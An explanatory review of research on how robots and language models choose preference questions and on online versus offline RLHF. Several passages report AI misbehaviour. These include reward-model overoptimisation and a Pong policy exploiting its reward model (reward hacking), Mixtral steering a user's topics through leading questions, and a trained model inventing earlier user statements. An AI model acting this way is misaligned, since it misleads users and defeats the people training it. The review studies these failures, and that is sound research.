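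Information gain avoids such questions without a separate bonus for easy ones, because the formula already subtracts the person's own uncertainty. The Stanford slides in *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the aim as a question where the "model is uncertain, but human can give a clear answer". A robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking, if the developer subtracts a penalty for each question.

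Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules with 15 people who judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and with 12 people who judged a real robot's arm movements. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one. On all three tasks, people found the information-gain questions easier. They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, although this difference was significant only in the two simulated tasks. Participants in the simulated tasks then compared the behaviour learned under each rule, and preferred the one from information gain.

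However, volume removal is a weak baseline for judging how easy questions are to answer, because it is known to favor options that look alike. In the same paper's simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. The participants had also ranked the relevant features before they started, to make their answers more consistent, which few people would do before using a household robot.

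As a system gets closer to knowing what someone wants, its questions also become harder to answer. Once it has a rough estimate of how much the person cares about a feature, a comparison is worth roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*x*², according to a formula in the Stanford slides, where *p* is the chance that the person picks A and *x* is how much the two options differ on that feature. Comparing identical options is worthless because *x* is zero. Among pairs that differ by the same amount, the most informative is the one that the person finds evenly matched. If someone can hardly decide between a route that is ten seconds faster and one that stays a metre farther away, the robot has learned how they trade time against distance. The shift towards harder questions fits the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, where information gain reduced wrong answers mainly among the early questions.

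The slides extend this formula to language models, where *x* is the difference between the model's last-layer features for two replies. The rule then favours pairs that differ in ways earlier questions haven't covered. According to the slides, the benefit should be largest when a developer can afford fewer than 10,000 comparisons. The slides also say that well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of annotation costs, but give no source.

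### When efficient questions are hard on people

All these calculations depend on a model of how people answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, a question is hard only if the two options have similar utilities. But people also lose track when the subject keeps changing, and have trouble comparing things that have little in common. A rule that ignores these difficulties will overestimate how much information the answers provide. If they raise the error rate on the clear trade-off from 10% to 20%, its information gain falls from 0.53 bits to 0.28, so the robot needs nearly twice as many questions.

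Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki argued in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (2019) that choosing questions purely for the robot's benefit can make the training worse by slowing people down or causing more errors. In their experiment, 26 people interacted with a NAO, a small humanoid robot, that used three strategies. The first was uncertainty sampling, a standard rule that asks about whatever the robot is least sure of. The second tried to minimise the person's workload by taking the flow of the questions into account. The third combined the other two and was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing. Racca's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning*, adds that the strategies also affected people's error rates and response times.

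This is evidence against uncertainty sampling more than against active selection in general. Like volume removal, uncertainty sampling doesn't account for whether the person can answer, so it would not favor any of the three coffee questions over the others. But information gain accounts for the order of questions only through what the robot has learned from the earlier ones. If someone has just answered two questions about the kitchen, a third may be easier to take in, but the formula doesn't score it higher for that.

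Active questioning can improve the teacher's experience. *Active Learning Improves the Teacher's Experience* (Reynaud, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, 2022) draws this conclusion from a case study on language grounding, which means connecting words to the things they refer to.

### A model in which some comparisons are unreliable

One way to deal with difficult questions is to put the difficulty into the formula that predicts the answers. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, start from the idea that people struggle both with options that are nearly identical and with options that are so different that there is no common ground for comparing them. They represent every option as a point in a space and the person's ideal as another point, and assume that people prefer the option closer to their ideal. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the squared distances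 of the two options from the ideal, the chance of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{D_B - D_A}{\sigma\sqrt{D_A^2 + D_B^2}}\right)$$

where σ sets the amount of noise and Φ is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a probability. The formula below the line grows with the distances, so people judge options less precisely the farther these are from what they want. Take the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model as Φ, and let σ be 0.5. For squared distances of 1 and 4, the person picks the closer option 81% of the time. For 100 and 103, the gap is the same, but the figure is only 51%. A standard model that looks only at the gap would predict the same percentage for both pairs.

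This model's assumption may be sensible, but it doesn't quite match the original idea. In the model, people still answer reliably about two wildly different options if one is close to their ideal. Their answers are unreliable when both options are far from what they want, relative to the difference between the options.

With this model, Nadagouda and colleagues can also construct a good question directly instead of scoring a list of candidates. Their method, Info-Synth, places the two options on opposite sides of its best guess at the person's ideal, so that both answers are equally likely. The options sit a moderate distance apart, along the direction in which that guess is most uncertain. This suits cases where a system can generate any option, such as the settings of a robot's controller. If the options come from a fixed collection, the method looks for an existing pair that resembles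 the one it would have constructed.

In tests on artificial data, Info-Synth did about as well as an earlier method for constructing questions when there was little noise, and clearly better when there was more. Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method wasn't designed for their response model. On a collection of Reddit post summaries, their method for fixed collections predicted one user's preferences about as accurately as a method that scored every available pair, and chose each question much faster. It also did best at tuning the controller of a simulated mobile robot. But the answers in these experiments came from simulations or an existing dataset, so the results show only that the method is fast and works well when people answer as the model assumes. Nobody has yet shown with live participants that its questions are easier to answer or that people answer them more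 reliably.

### Asking about what the person forgot to show

People also don't always focus on the same things as the model. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may concentrate so hard on keeping the cup away from a laptop that they forget to keep it away from other people. This matters because many robots learn from demonstrations before they ask anything. Bıyık and colleagues (2021) prove that this order is best under their assumptions. Demonstrations are equally useful whenever the person gives them, but questions are more useful afterward because the robot can ask about what the demonstrations left unclear.

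The argument assumes that the robot interprets the demonstrations correctly. If careless demonstrations leave the coffee robot 99% sure that speed matters more, the score for the clear trade-off question drops from 0.53 bits to 0.02. The score depends on the robot's current beliefs, so a robot that is confident but wrong gives a low score to questions that could correct it. Even if it does ask, it needs three "B" answers in a row before it rates the distance hypothesis as more likely.

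Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the robot's belief before it asks any questions. The robot uses an earlier method to work out from the demonstrations which features the person taught well and which they neglected. A language model helps identify features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones hardly matter. When it then chooses questions by ordinary information gain, it asks about the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them.

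The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those. It then treats the answer as a judgement about those features alone. Asking the person to focus addresses a different problem from the corrected belief, which helps the robot choose a question about distance but can't stop the person from answering based on speed.

In simulations, a robot arm carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop, after ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. The corrected belief led to 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one combination. The instructions about where to focus had mixed effects. When the demonstrations neglected only one feature, the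 instructions helped at first, but performance later declined. Answers about one feature alone don't show how the person would balance it against the others.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, each of whom tried the corrected and uncorrected beliefs, with and without instructions. After ten questions on each of two tasks, correcting the belief and giving instructions had each significantly improved what the robot learned, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects. The instructions also made questions easier to answer and reduced participants' workload, which the corrected belief didn't affect. Participants still didn't significantly prefer having instructions. One "liked balancing" the features without help, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

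Merker and colleagues told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person, and showed them three examples of good behaviour, so the participants weren't expressing their own preferences. The robot also received a correct list of the neglected features, which it would have to infer in real use. When the simulated robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded a good estimate and needed several answers to recover. The study is good evidence that directing people's attention helps them convey a known goal, but weaker evidence that it helps people who are still working out how much they mind a robot coming close.

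Merker and colleagues also had 12 other people correct the robot by moving its arm, and compared this with the questions that came with instructions. Answering questions was far less physically demanding (3.8 compared with 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire), but overall workload didn't differ significantly (17.4 compared with 24.2).

### Asking people to adjust their limits

The methods above all look for better comparisons. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents Active-MoSH, a system that lets people answer by moving limits instead. It is for decisions with several competing goals, and the person sets a target and a strict limit for each one. A doctor planning radiation treatment might aim to cover more than 95% of a tumour but refuse any plan that covers less than 90%.

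The system shows a few options, and the person responds by moving one target or limit. The system treats the options closest to the new value as the most relevant and updates its belief about both the limits and the relative importance of the goals. It then chooses a new set of options that should include something close to the best available choice under any preferences that are still plausible. This is closer to expected value of information than to information gain, because the system scores a set by the quality of the choice it would allow. Another component looks slightly beyond the person's limits for better options they may have missed.

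In simulations, Chen and colleagues compared Active-MoSH with methods that ask for pairwise choices, full rankings or partial rankings and use information gain to select the options. Over ten rounds on four problems, including a real radiation case, Active-MoSH often found better options than the other methods. But the simulated user moved its limits by fixed rules, and its true preferences had the same structure of targets and limits that Active-MoSH assumes. Real users may not have such preferences, or may move a limit just to see what happens.

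Chen and colleagues then recruited 21 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose AI-generated photos for magazine covers. The participants had to balance realism against vivid colours to match an editorial goal, and used each of the four interfaces once. By the second round, Active-MoSH had shown them better options than pairs or full rankings had, but the differences were only just significant (p = 0.05 for both), and the difference from partial rankings wasn't significant (p = 0.07). Participants trusted Active-MoSH more than the other interfaces, but also found it more tiring. On a five-point scale, they rated its mental effort at 3.75, compared with 2.75 for pairs and 2.25 for full rankings.

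Chen and colleagues also tried to measure confidence from people's behaviour. They divided the number of the round in which a good option first appeared by the total number of rounds, on the theory that confident people stop soon after they see something good. Active-MoSH had no significant advantage at first. After people had used it four times in a row, its score of 0.82 was significantly higher than those of the other interfaces, but their users hadn't had the same practice. The measure also oddly gives higher scores when good options appear later. Someone who stops one round after seeing a good cover scores 0.5 if it appeared in round one and 0.9 if it appeared in round nine.

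In a case study, one expert used the four interfaces to plan radiation treatment for three past patients with cervical cancer. The expert had 30 minutes for each plan and six goals to balance. Chen and colleagues scored the plans relative to the ones doctors had originally approved, which count as 1. The expert's plans averaged 1.11 with Active-MoSH and 0.80 with pairs. In one case, the Active-MoSH plan covered slightly more of the tumour than the approved plan and gave the bladder a lower dose, while the best plan the expert found with pairs was worse on both.

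These differences are large, and a doctor who already thinks in terms of dose limits may well find it easier to state those limits than to choose between pairs of plans. But the differences come from one expert and three cases. In both the human study and the case study, the interfaces differed in the kind of answer they collected as well as in how they selected the options, so the results can't show how much of the advantage came from choosing better questions. Chen and colleagues separated the two only in simulation, where they replaced their selection method with random options and left the rest of the system unchanged.

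## What changes when a language model asks in words?

People who are learning a task mostly ask about particular aspects of it, and rarely ask which of two finished results is better. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, showed 12 people videos of four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to represent making a sandwich. The participants could question the experimenter before and during their own attempts, and each asked roughly 41 questions. About 82% of these were feature questions, which concern one aspect of the task in general, such as "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" Another 14% asked whether an action or a whole attempt was right, and 4% asked for a demonstration. Most questions (81%) called for a yes or no, although the instructions encouraged people to ask anything they liked.

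A question about one feature can settle many comparisons at once. Suppose a traveller has 20 flights to choose from, half of them direct. The flights form 190 pairs, and in 100 of them one flight is direct and the other isn't. If the flights are otherwise alike, the answer to "do you mind layovers?" settles all 100. The system can also learn about layovers from a choice between two flights, but the flights usually differ in price and departure time as well, so it has to work out which difference decided the choice.

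But the answer doesn't show how much the traveller minds a layover. She may accept one to save $200 but not to save $50. If the direct flights all cost more, the system may not be able to tell from a plain "yes" which flight she prefers in any of the 100 pairs.

Cakmak and Thomaz then had 18 people teach three kitchen skills to Simon, a humanoid robot that asked scripted questions. Thirteen thought the feature questions were the smartest, but some had trouble understanding them. Ten found it easiest to watch a movement and say whether it was right, although the overall difference in ease wasn't significant. Each skill always came with the same type of question, so the skills may have influenced these opinions. Most people gave Simon a plain yes or no even when their real answer had a condition. One wrote afterwards, but never told the robot, that their "yes" about pouring cereal "would only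 work for a full box".

### Generative active task elicitation

A language model can write its own questions and make some sense of "it depends". Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, use one for both jobs. They call the method generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and introduced it in a 2023 version of the paper. It works like this:

1. A prompt gives GPT-4 a description of the subject and all the questions and answers so far, and tells it to write the most informative next question.
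2. The person replies in their own words.
3. The program adds the question and the reply to the transcript and returns to step 1, until five minutes are up.
4. For each new case, GPT-4 reads the transcript and estimates the probability that this person would say yes to it.

This loop has no reward model and no training. Everything the system learns about the person stays in the transcript as text.

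Li and colleagues tested three types of question. In the first, GPT-4 generates an example for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. The second is a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" The third is an open question, such as one about the person's hobbies. They also tried unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself or strayed from the task.

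The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles people want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Some participants answered GATE's questions, while others spent up to five minutes writing instructions for the model. For the articles, two other groups judged real examples, which the program picked either at random or for variety. Everyone then judged a fixed set of test cases. If GPT-4 gave a 0.8 probability that a person would say yes, it scored 0.8 when they said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues tracked how much this score improved over the five minutes, so a method that learned quickly did better than one that reached the same score late.

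Open questions beat the non-GATE methods for articles and emails, and roughly matched written instructions for the moral cases. For emails, though, written instructions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information, and open questions weren't significantly better than no information. For all three subjects, GATE's advantage was less clear by the end of the five minutes, so part of its benefit is speed. The comparison with the two methods that used real examples is weak evidence about information gain, because neither method used it.

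People generally found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less so. The easiest formats were judging examples and answering yes or no, so the accuracy of the open questions required some extra effort from people.

Free answers can also be misread. One participant said "no" when asked whether an email address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu" as valid. The two answers are consistent if the participant meant that a full stop isn't required, but Li and colleagues treat the first as noise. When they used GPT-4o to make the predictions, it predicted from the "no" that the participant would reject the address, whereas GPT-4 still predicted that the participant would accept it.

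### Letting one model choose the question and another phrase it

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that divides the work between GPT-4 and a separate probabilistic model. GPT-4 first lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The probabilistic model estimates how much weight the reader gives to each feature. To choose a question, it compares imaginary articles that each have two of the ten features. The 45 possible combinations form 990 pairs, and the model picks the pair with the highest information gain. GPT-4 turns that pair into an ordinary question with two sample articles. The reader picks one, and the probabilistic model updates its weights using the Bradley–Terry formula.

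About 40 people tried each version of the system, then chose between real *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions improved more than those of any version in which GPT-4 chose the questions, made the predictions, or did both. Even with the same questions and answers, the probabilistic model's predictions improved more than GPT-4's. When the questions weren't phrased in words, people had to interpret the raw feature lists themselves, and the system learned much less about them. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

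Handa and colleagues measured each method's improvement from its own starting accuracy, which favours methods that start low. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than pairwise comparisons, but OPEN's probabilistic model can't use free-form answers. Handa and colleagues suggest making the model compatible with such answers as future work.

### From vague wishes to an itinerary

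A person may also want a finished plan instead of predictions about what they like. Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, built a trip planner that turns conversation into an optimisation problem. The user names a city and describes the kind of places they enjoy. GPT-4 suggests sights, with reasons, and the user selects some of them and describes the trip they want, such as one with as many stops as possible and less time at each. From this description, GPT-4 scores each sight from 0 to 10 and estimates how long a visit should take. Google Maps supplies the walking times, and the user sets a time limit for the whole trip. A conventional solver, a program that searches for the best solution under fixed rules, then looks for the route within that limit that has the highest total score after a small penalty for time. The user can look at the result, revise the description and run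 the solver again.

The model's guesses matter a great deal here. Suppose a visitor has four hours, and GPT-4 produces these numbers, with walking included:

| Sight | Score | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 9 | 3 hours |
| Church | 6 | 2 hours |
| Market | 5 | 1.5 hours |

The solver picks the church and the market, which give 11 points in three and a half hours. It drops the museum, even though the museum has the highest score. If GPT-4 had estimated two hours for the museum, the solver would have picked the museum and the church, for 15 points in four hours. The visitor may never have said anything about how long to stay. One participant in the study wanted to know why the system had left certain places out.

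Twelve people each planned three trips, two with versions of LAPPI and one with Google Maps, web search, ChatGPT and a spreadsheet. They found LAPPI easier and more efficient, thought its suggested sights matched their preferences better, and had more confidence in the resulting plan. All 24 LAPPI plans kept to the time limit, while four of the 12 made with the ordinary tools broke it. But participants didn't rate the final LAPPI plans as significantly closer to their preferences (p = 0.174), although Kuroki and colleagues conclude that the system successfully captured what users wanted. The study doesn't establish a difference, but with only 12 people it could easily have missed a real one.

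The case for using a solver is stronger. When GPT-4 planned routes from the same scores and times, it collected about 28 points on average, compared with about 38 for the solver. These points measure how well a route does according to the scores, not whether the scores were right.

### Do models ask enough, and do they use the answers?

All the experiments above had human participants. Much of the newer work uses simulated users instead, typically a second language model with a hidden profile of preferences. Researchers can then run thousands of conversations, but a simulated user has tidier preferences than a person and doesn't get bored.

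In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models problems in subjects from mathematics to social reasoning. Each simulated user had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as plain language or reassurance. The researchers told the models to find out these preferences first and allowed five turns, but the models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task (29%), the reply after asking suited the user less well than one written without asking. Conversations with more questions tended to produce better replies. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions, asking more helped in social reasoning and hurt in mathematics and science.

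PrefDisco tested models including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4, so its figures may not hold for current models. It also can't show how often a chatbot asks unprompted, because every model was told to ask. Without those instructions, the models would presumably have asked even less.

Training can improve a model's questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly trained a model on those of its own questions that made a good reply more probable. After two rounds, its replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a trained model learned to ask broad questions for about five turns and then more specific ones. The untrained model did badly, partly because the simulated user often couldn't find the relevant answer in its own profile.

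A good question doesn't help if the model later ignores the answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, found that even GPT-4o often generated hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and more often as the conversation grew longer. Their method has the language model generate many hypotheses and check each one against every earlier answer. If someone has said they hate horror films, the program discards any hypothesis in which they would enjoy one. The language model then proposes several questions, and the program asks the one with the highest information gain. In the guessing game 20 Questions, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask. Choudhury and colleagues also report better film recommendations.

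*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a user's answer affects the next question. The paper's system, CAPE, learns from many complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. If a new user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE may ask next about formal definitions. A statistical model with about 12,000 parameters chooses the questions, and a language model writes only the final reply. When two simulated users gave different answers to the same question, CAPE's next question differed in 39–62% of cases. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, changed its next question in 0–28% of cases, and in mathematics it asked everyone the same questions.

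Bose and colleagues scored the replies on a scale where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is one written with the user's full profile. Averaged over four subjects, CAPE scored 80.8 after five questions and the trained language model scored 68.5. A system that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences scored 75.5, so CAPE's questions added only about five points. Another language model, CollabLLM, changed its question often (in 28–44% of cases) but scored only 20–26, because it kept to generic topics such as the user's background.

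The same project shows how simulated users can mislead. When Bose and colleagues made their simulated users more talkative, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to make up earlier statements by the user. The simulated user went along with this, whereas a real person would be more likely to object.

### Leading questions

The wording of a question can suggest its answer. Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that people added "right?" when they strongly expected a yes, and proposed that robots could use such wording to show what they expect. This is useful when the person knows the answer and can correct a mistake. It is riskier with preferences, which people may still be forming as they answer. Someone who has never thought about layovers may simply agree when asked, "You'd rather avoid layovers, right?"

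Language models can also steer people by choosing what to ask about. Li, Tamkin and colleagues describe a conversation in which Mixtral, an open model, learned that a user loved post-apocalyptic fiction and then asked about little else. More than ten turns later, the user asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked how running could build resilience, including in emergencies. A participant in the study by Handa and colleagues had a similar complaint about GPT-4's open questions, saying the chatbot acted "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

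Li, Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether GATE had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared how many people said yes after answering GATE's questions with how many did so after writing their own instructions. The proportions were similar, which suggests there was no large shift in one direction, but shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The check also covers only the judgements people made afterwards. If someone agreed with a leading question out of politeness and then judged the test cases as they always would have, the transcript would contain a misleading answer that the check could not detect. Comparing people's answers to neutral and leading versions of the same question would be a better test, but none of these studies did this.

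### What people say and what they choose

Even a neutral question can lead someone to state a principle they don't follow. One of GATE's participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". People also overestimated how much their written instructions covered. For articles, they rated coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

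Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten article features by importance and used the rankings to predict their choices. These predictions were worse than those from the weights OPEN had learned from comparisons. OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking, so the result doesn't prove that people are wrong about what matters to them. Much of the problem may be that a ranking, like a "yes" about layovers, leaves out how much each feature matters.

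After someone states a principle, a sensible system would therefore offer a choice that tests it. If the traveller says she minds layovers, it can offer her a direct flight for $400 and an otherwise similar one with a stop for $300. If she takes the cheaper flight, the system can infer that avoiding a stop is probably worth less than $100 to her, though she may still mind layovers.

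## What does asking throughout training achieve that asking once does not?

A reward model is reliable only for the kinds of outcomes that people have judged, and training moves the policy away from them. Suppose a developer wants a model to write good summaries, and its first attempts run from 20 to 60 words. People prefer the longer ones, which leave out less. The true utility peaks at 100 words and then falls, but none of these summaries is long enough to reveal that. A simple reward model that draws a straight line through the answers will treat every extra word as an improvement:

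| Length of summary | True utility | Reward model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 60 words | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 words | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 200 words | 0 | 6.3 |

The reward model predicts that people will choose a 200-word summary over a 60-word one 98.5% of the time, but they would actually do so only 11% of the time. Because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highest, its summaries keep getting longer after they pass the best length. Asking people a few questions about 200-word summaries would expose the mistake, but nobody asks those questions under one-time calibration.

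*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes overoptimisation, in which a fixed reward model's score keeps rising while quality as people would judge it improves at first and then often declines. Training steers the system towards the reward model's errors because it favours high-scoring outcomes, whether they are good or just overrated.

The mismatch can be severe even before tuning begins. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on replies from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models. On pairs of replies from the model the developers wanted to tune, it agreed with human assessors 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

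### The endless Pong rally

Christiano and colleagues met this problem in 2017, when they brought preference queries to deep neural networks. Their system learned simulated robot tasks and Atari games from people who compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. People picked the better clip, called a tie or said they couldn't tell, taking three to five seconds per question on average. Each robot task used 700 answers and each game 5,500, which took people between half an hour and five hours. With 900 answers, a simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips, a task with no ready-made reward formula.

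In the full system, people kept comparing clips while the policy trained. Christiano and colleagues also tested a version that collected all the comparisons at the beginning, and it performed poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. An untrained player presumably loses many points and wins few, so the reward model would have learned little about winning from the early clips, and a policy could earn high reward by never letting the ball past.

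This comparison used synthetic labels, meaning that a program answered each question by checking which clip had earned more reward in the game. Careless or inconsistent people therefore can't explain the failure. Accurate answers about early behaviour were not enough. Because no people answered the questions, the comparison also can't show whether real people would keep answering well throughout training.

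The full system asked most often at the start. A quarter of the robot comparisons, and 500 of the 5,500 for each game, showed the behavior of an untrained policy, because training needs a reasonable reward model from the first step. The system then asked less often. For the robots, the rate was proportional to 2,000,000/(*T* + 2,000,000), where *T* is the number of frames so far, so it fell to half its initial value after 2 million frames and a quarter after 6 million. The later questions kept the reward model up to date as the policy reached new situations. For the games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, which gave new answers more weight and eventually removed the earliest ones, including mistaken ones.

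### Tests with human answers

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared the two schedules with real people. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human answers for each version. Each answer picked the best of four summaries. For the offline version, people judged only summaries from the original model. For the online version, they kept judging summaries from the model as it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. In head-to-head comparisons of a separate set of summaries from the two finished models, the online version won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles.

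These figures are uncertain because training runs varied considerably and were expensive to repeat with human labellers. In the same Reddit experiment, a model trained on 30,000 answers beat one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Extra answers shouldn't make a model worse, so chance differences between runs can probably produce a gap nearly as large as the one between online and offline training. The similar results on both datasets are somewhat more convincing together than either is alone.

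Bai and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained two policies with identical settings, each using a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons. One set came entirely from early models. In the other, a third came from early models, a third from replies that a reward model rated best of several, and a third from policies that had already gone through RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so answers about better replies helped more than the same number of answers about early ones. The test doesn't show that the mixture saved human effort overall, because the policies that wrote the later replies had learned from earlier answers.

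Developers who keep asking get more relevant answers, but later questions are harder because the replies being compared are often closer in quality. A reward model trained on all of Bai and colleagues' data predicted 74% of choices between early replies, 70% between the selected ones, and 67% between replies from the trained policies. *Llama 2* (2023) reports the same trend at Meta, which collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the models improved, annotators marked a sharply growing share of pairs as nearly equal or said they were unsure.

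*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) replaced people with a large reward model so that true quality could be measured over four rounds of 1,000 prompts each. After the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once training had taken it far enough from its starting point, but after the fourth it stayed positive at similar distances. This was true even when the reward model used for training learned only from the latest round, so newer answers helped without a larger training set. Pooling the data from all four rounds worked best. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

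New answers repaired the reward model more easily than they repaired the policy. In a version where each round continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had overoptimised didn't recover even after the reward model was updated. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach.

### Where does DeepMind's tenfold saving come from?

Asghari and colleagues compared the schedules on a larger scale in March 2026. They tuned a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters in four ways:

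| Version | Source of the replies | Updates | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | After all the answers | Random |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | Every 400 batches of 64, from scratch | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every batch of 64 | Random pair from 16 replies |
| Online with chosen questions | Current policy | After every batch of 64 | The pair, out of 16 replies, with the most disagreement |

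They measured how often each tuned model's replies would beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With the same number of answers, the other three versions did much better than the offline one. The version with chosen questions needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the offline version's result with 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier researchers had reported that choosing informative questions cut the number of answers needed by a factor of two to five.

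The tenfold saving belongs to continual updating and query choice together. Asghari and colleagues plot the online version without chosen questions, but give no equivalent figure for it. The gap between the two online versions is a fairly clean measure of query choice, since they otherwise differ mainly in the small networks that estimate uncertainty. (Disagreement among 100 of these networks picks the pair, a form of the ensemble rule described earlier.)

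The gap between offline and online is harder to interpret, because the two versions differ in more than timing. The online version trained its policy on the replies the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 16, while the offline version used random pairs. Some of the online version's advantage may come from this way of choosing replies, which might help an offline system too.

Asghari and colleagues also fix a problem specific to online training, which they call "tanking", where earlier methods would improve for a while and then collapse. They add a small positive number to the signal that each reply receives. If that number were 0.05, the signals of +0.23 and −0.23 in the earlier example would become +0.28 and −0.18, so the update would raise the policy's own replies slightly more than it lowered them. Saving an earlier copy of the policy or learning more slowly also avoids or delays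 the collapse, but both gave worse results.

The reward model that stood in for people was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on real human choices. It turned its scores into answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learners also assume. It also judged the finished models, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would appear to have improved. The experiment is strong evidence that asking well-chosen questions throughout training gets more information from a consistent judge, but this may not hold for people who get tired or change their minds.

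The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold reduction in the answers needed is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves to their results and extended them to predict that offline training would need 1 billion answers to match online training with 1 million. One billion is 5,000 times as many answers as they gave the offline version.

### Getting the policy to try something new

Asking people only about the current policy's replies can miss better ones. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) says that online methods in general remain limited by what the model produces. If a policy writes an excellent kind of reply once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 questions with two replies each have an 18% chance of including one. Bai and colleagues note that RLHF also tends to make a policy's output less varied. They partly compensated by collecting comparisons from several versions of the model at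 once.

Some methods therefore reward the policy for trying replies whose quality is uncertain. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worry that a policy may drop a promising kind of reply after a few unlucky answers and then never collect the evidence to correct itself. Their method describes each pair of replies by a list of features, ψ, and keeps a table, *V*, of how well past comparisons cover each direction in the space of features. A pair receives a bonus proportional to

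$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}$$

In a single direction, the bonus is divided by the square root of the sum of a constant and the number of past comparisons. If the constant is 1, the bonus falls to a tenth of its original size after 99 comparisons of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over other exploration methods.

Optimism about uncertain replies can also waste questions. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three possible replies. A has a utility of 1, while B and C both have 0. A learner that knows little about how B and C compare with A may consider both promising, so it produces them and asks people to choose between them, which teaches it nothing about A. Li and Yan prove that an existing method has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck in this way. The time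 it stays stuck grows exponentially with the ratio of the range of possible utilities to the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting policy. If that ratio is 10, the method can stay stuck for about 11,000 rounds.

Other methods compare a reply from the current policy with one from the starting policy, as *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) does. Li and Yan show that this pairing can be inefficient too, because if the starting policy mostly writes poor replies, the new reply nearly always wins and people's answers carry little information. They propose comparing replies from the two most recent policies, so that the standard rises as the system learns.

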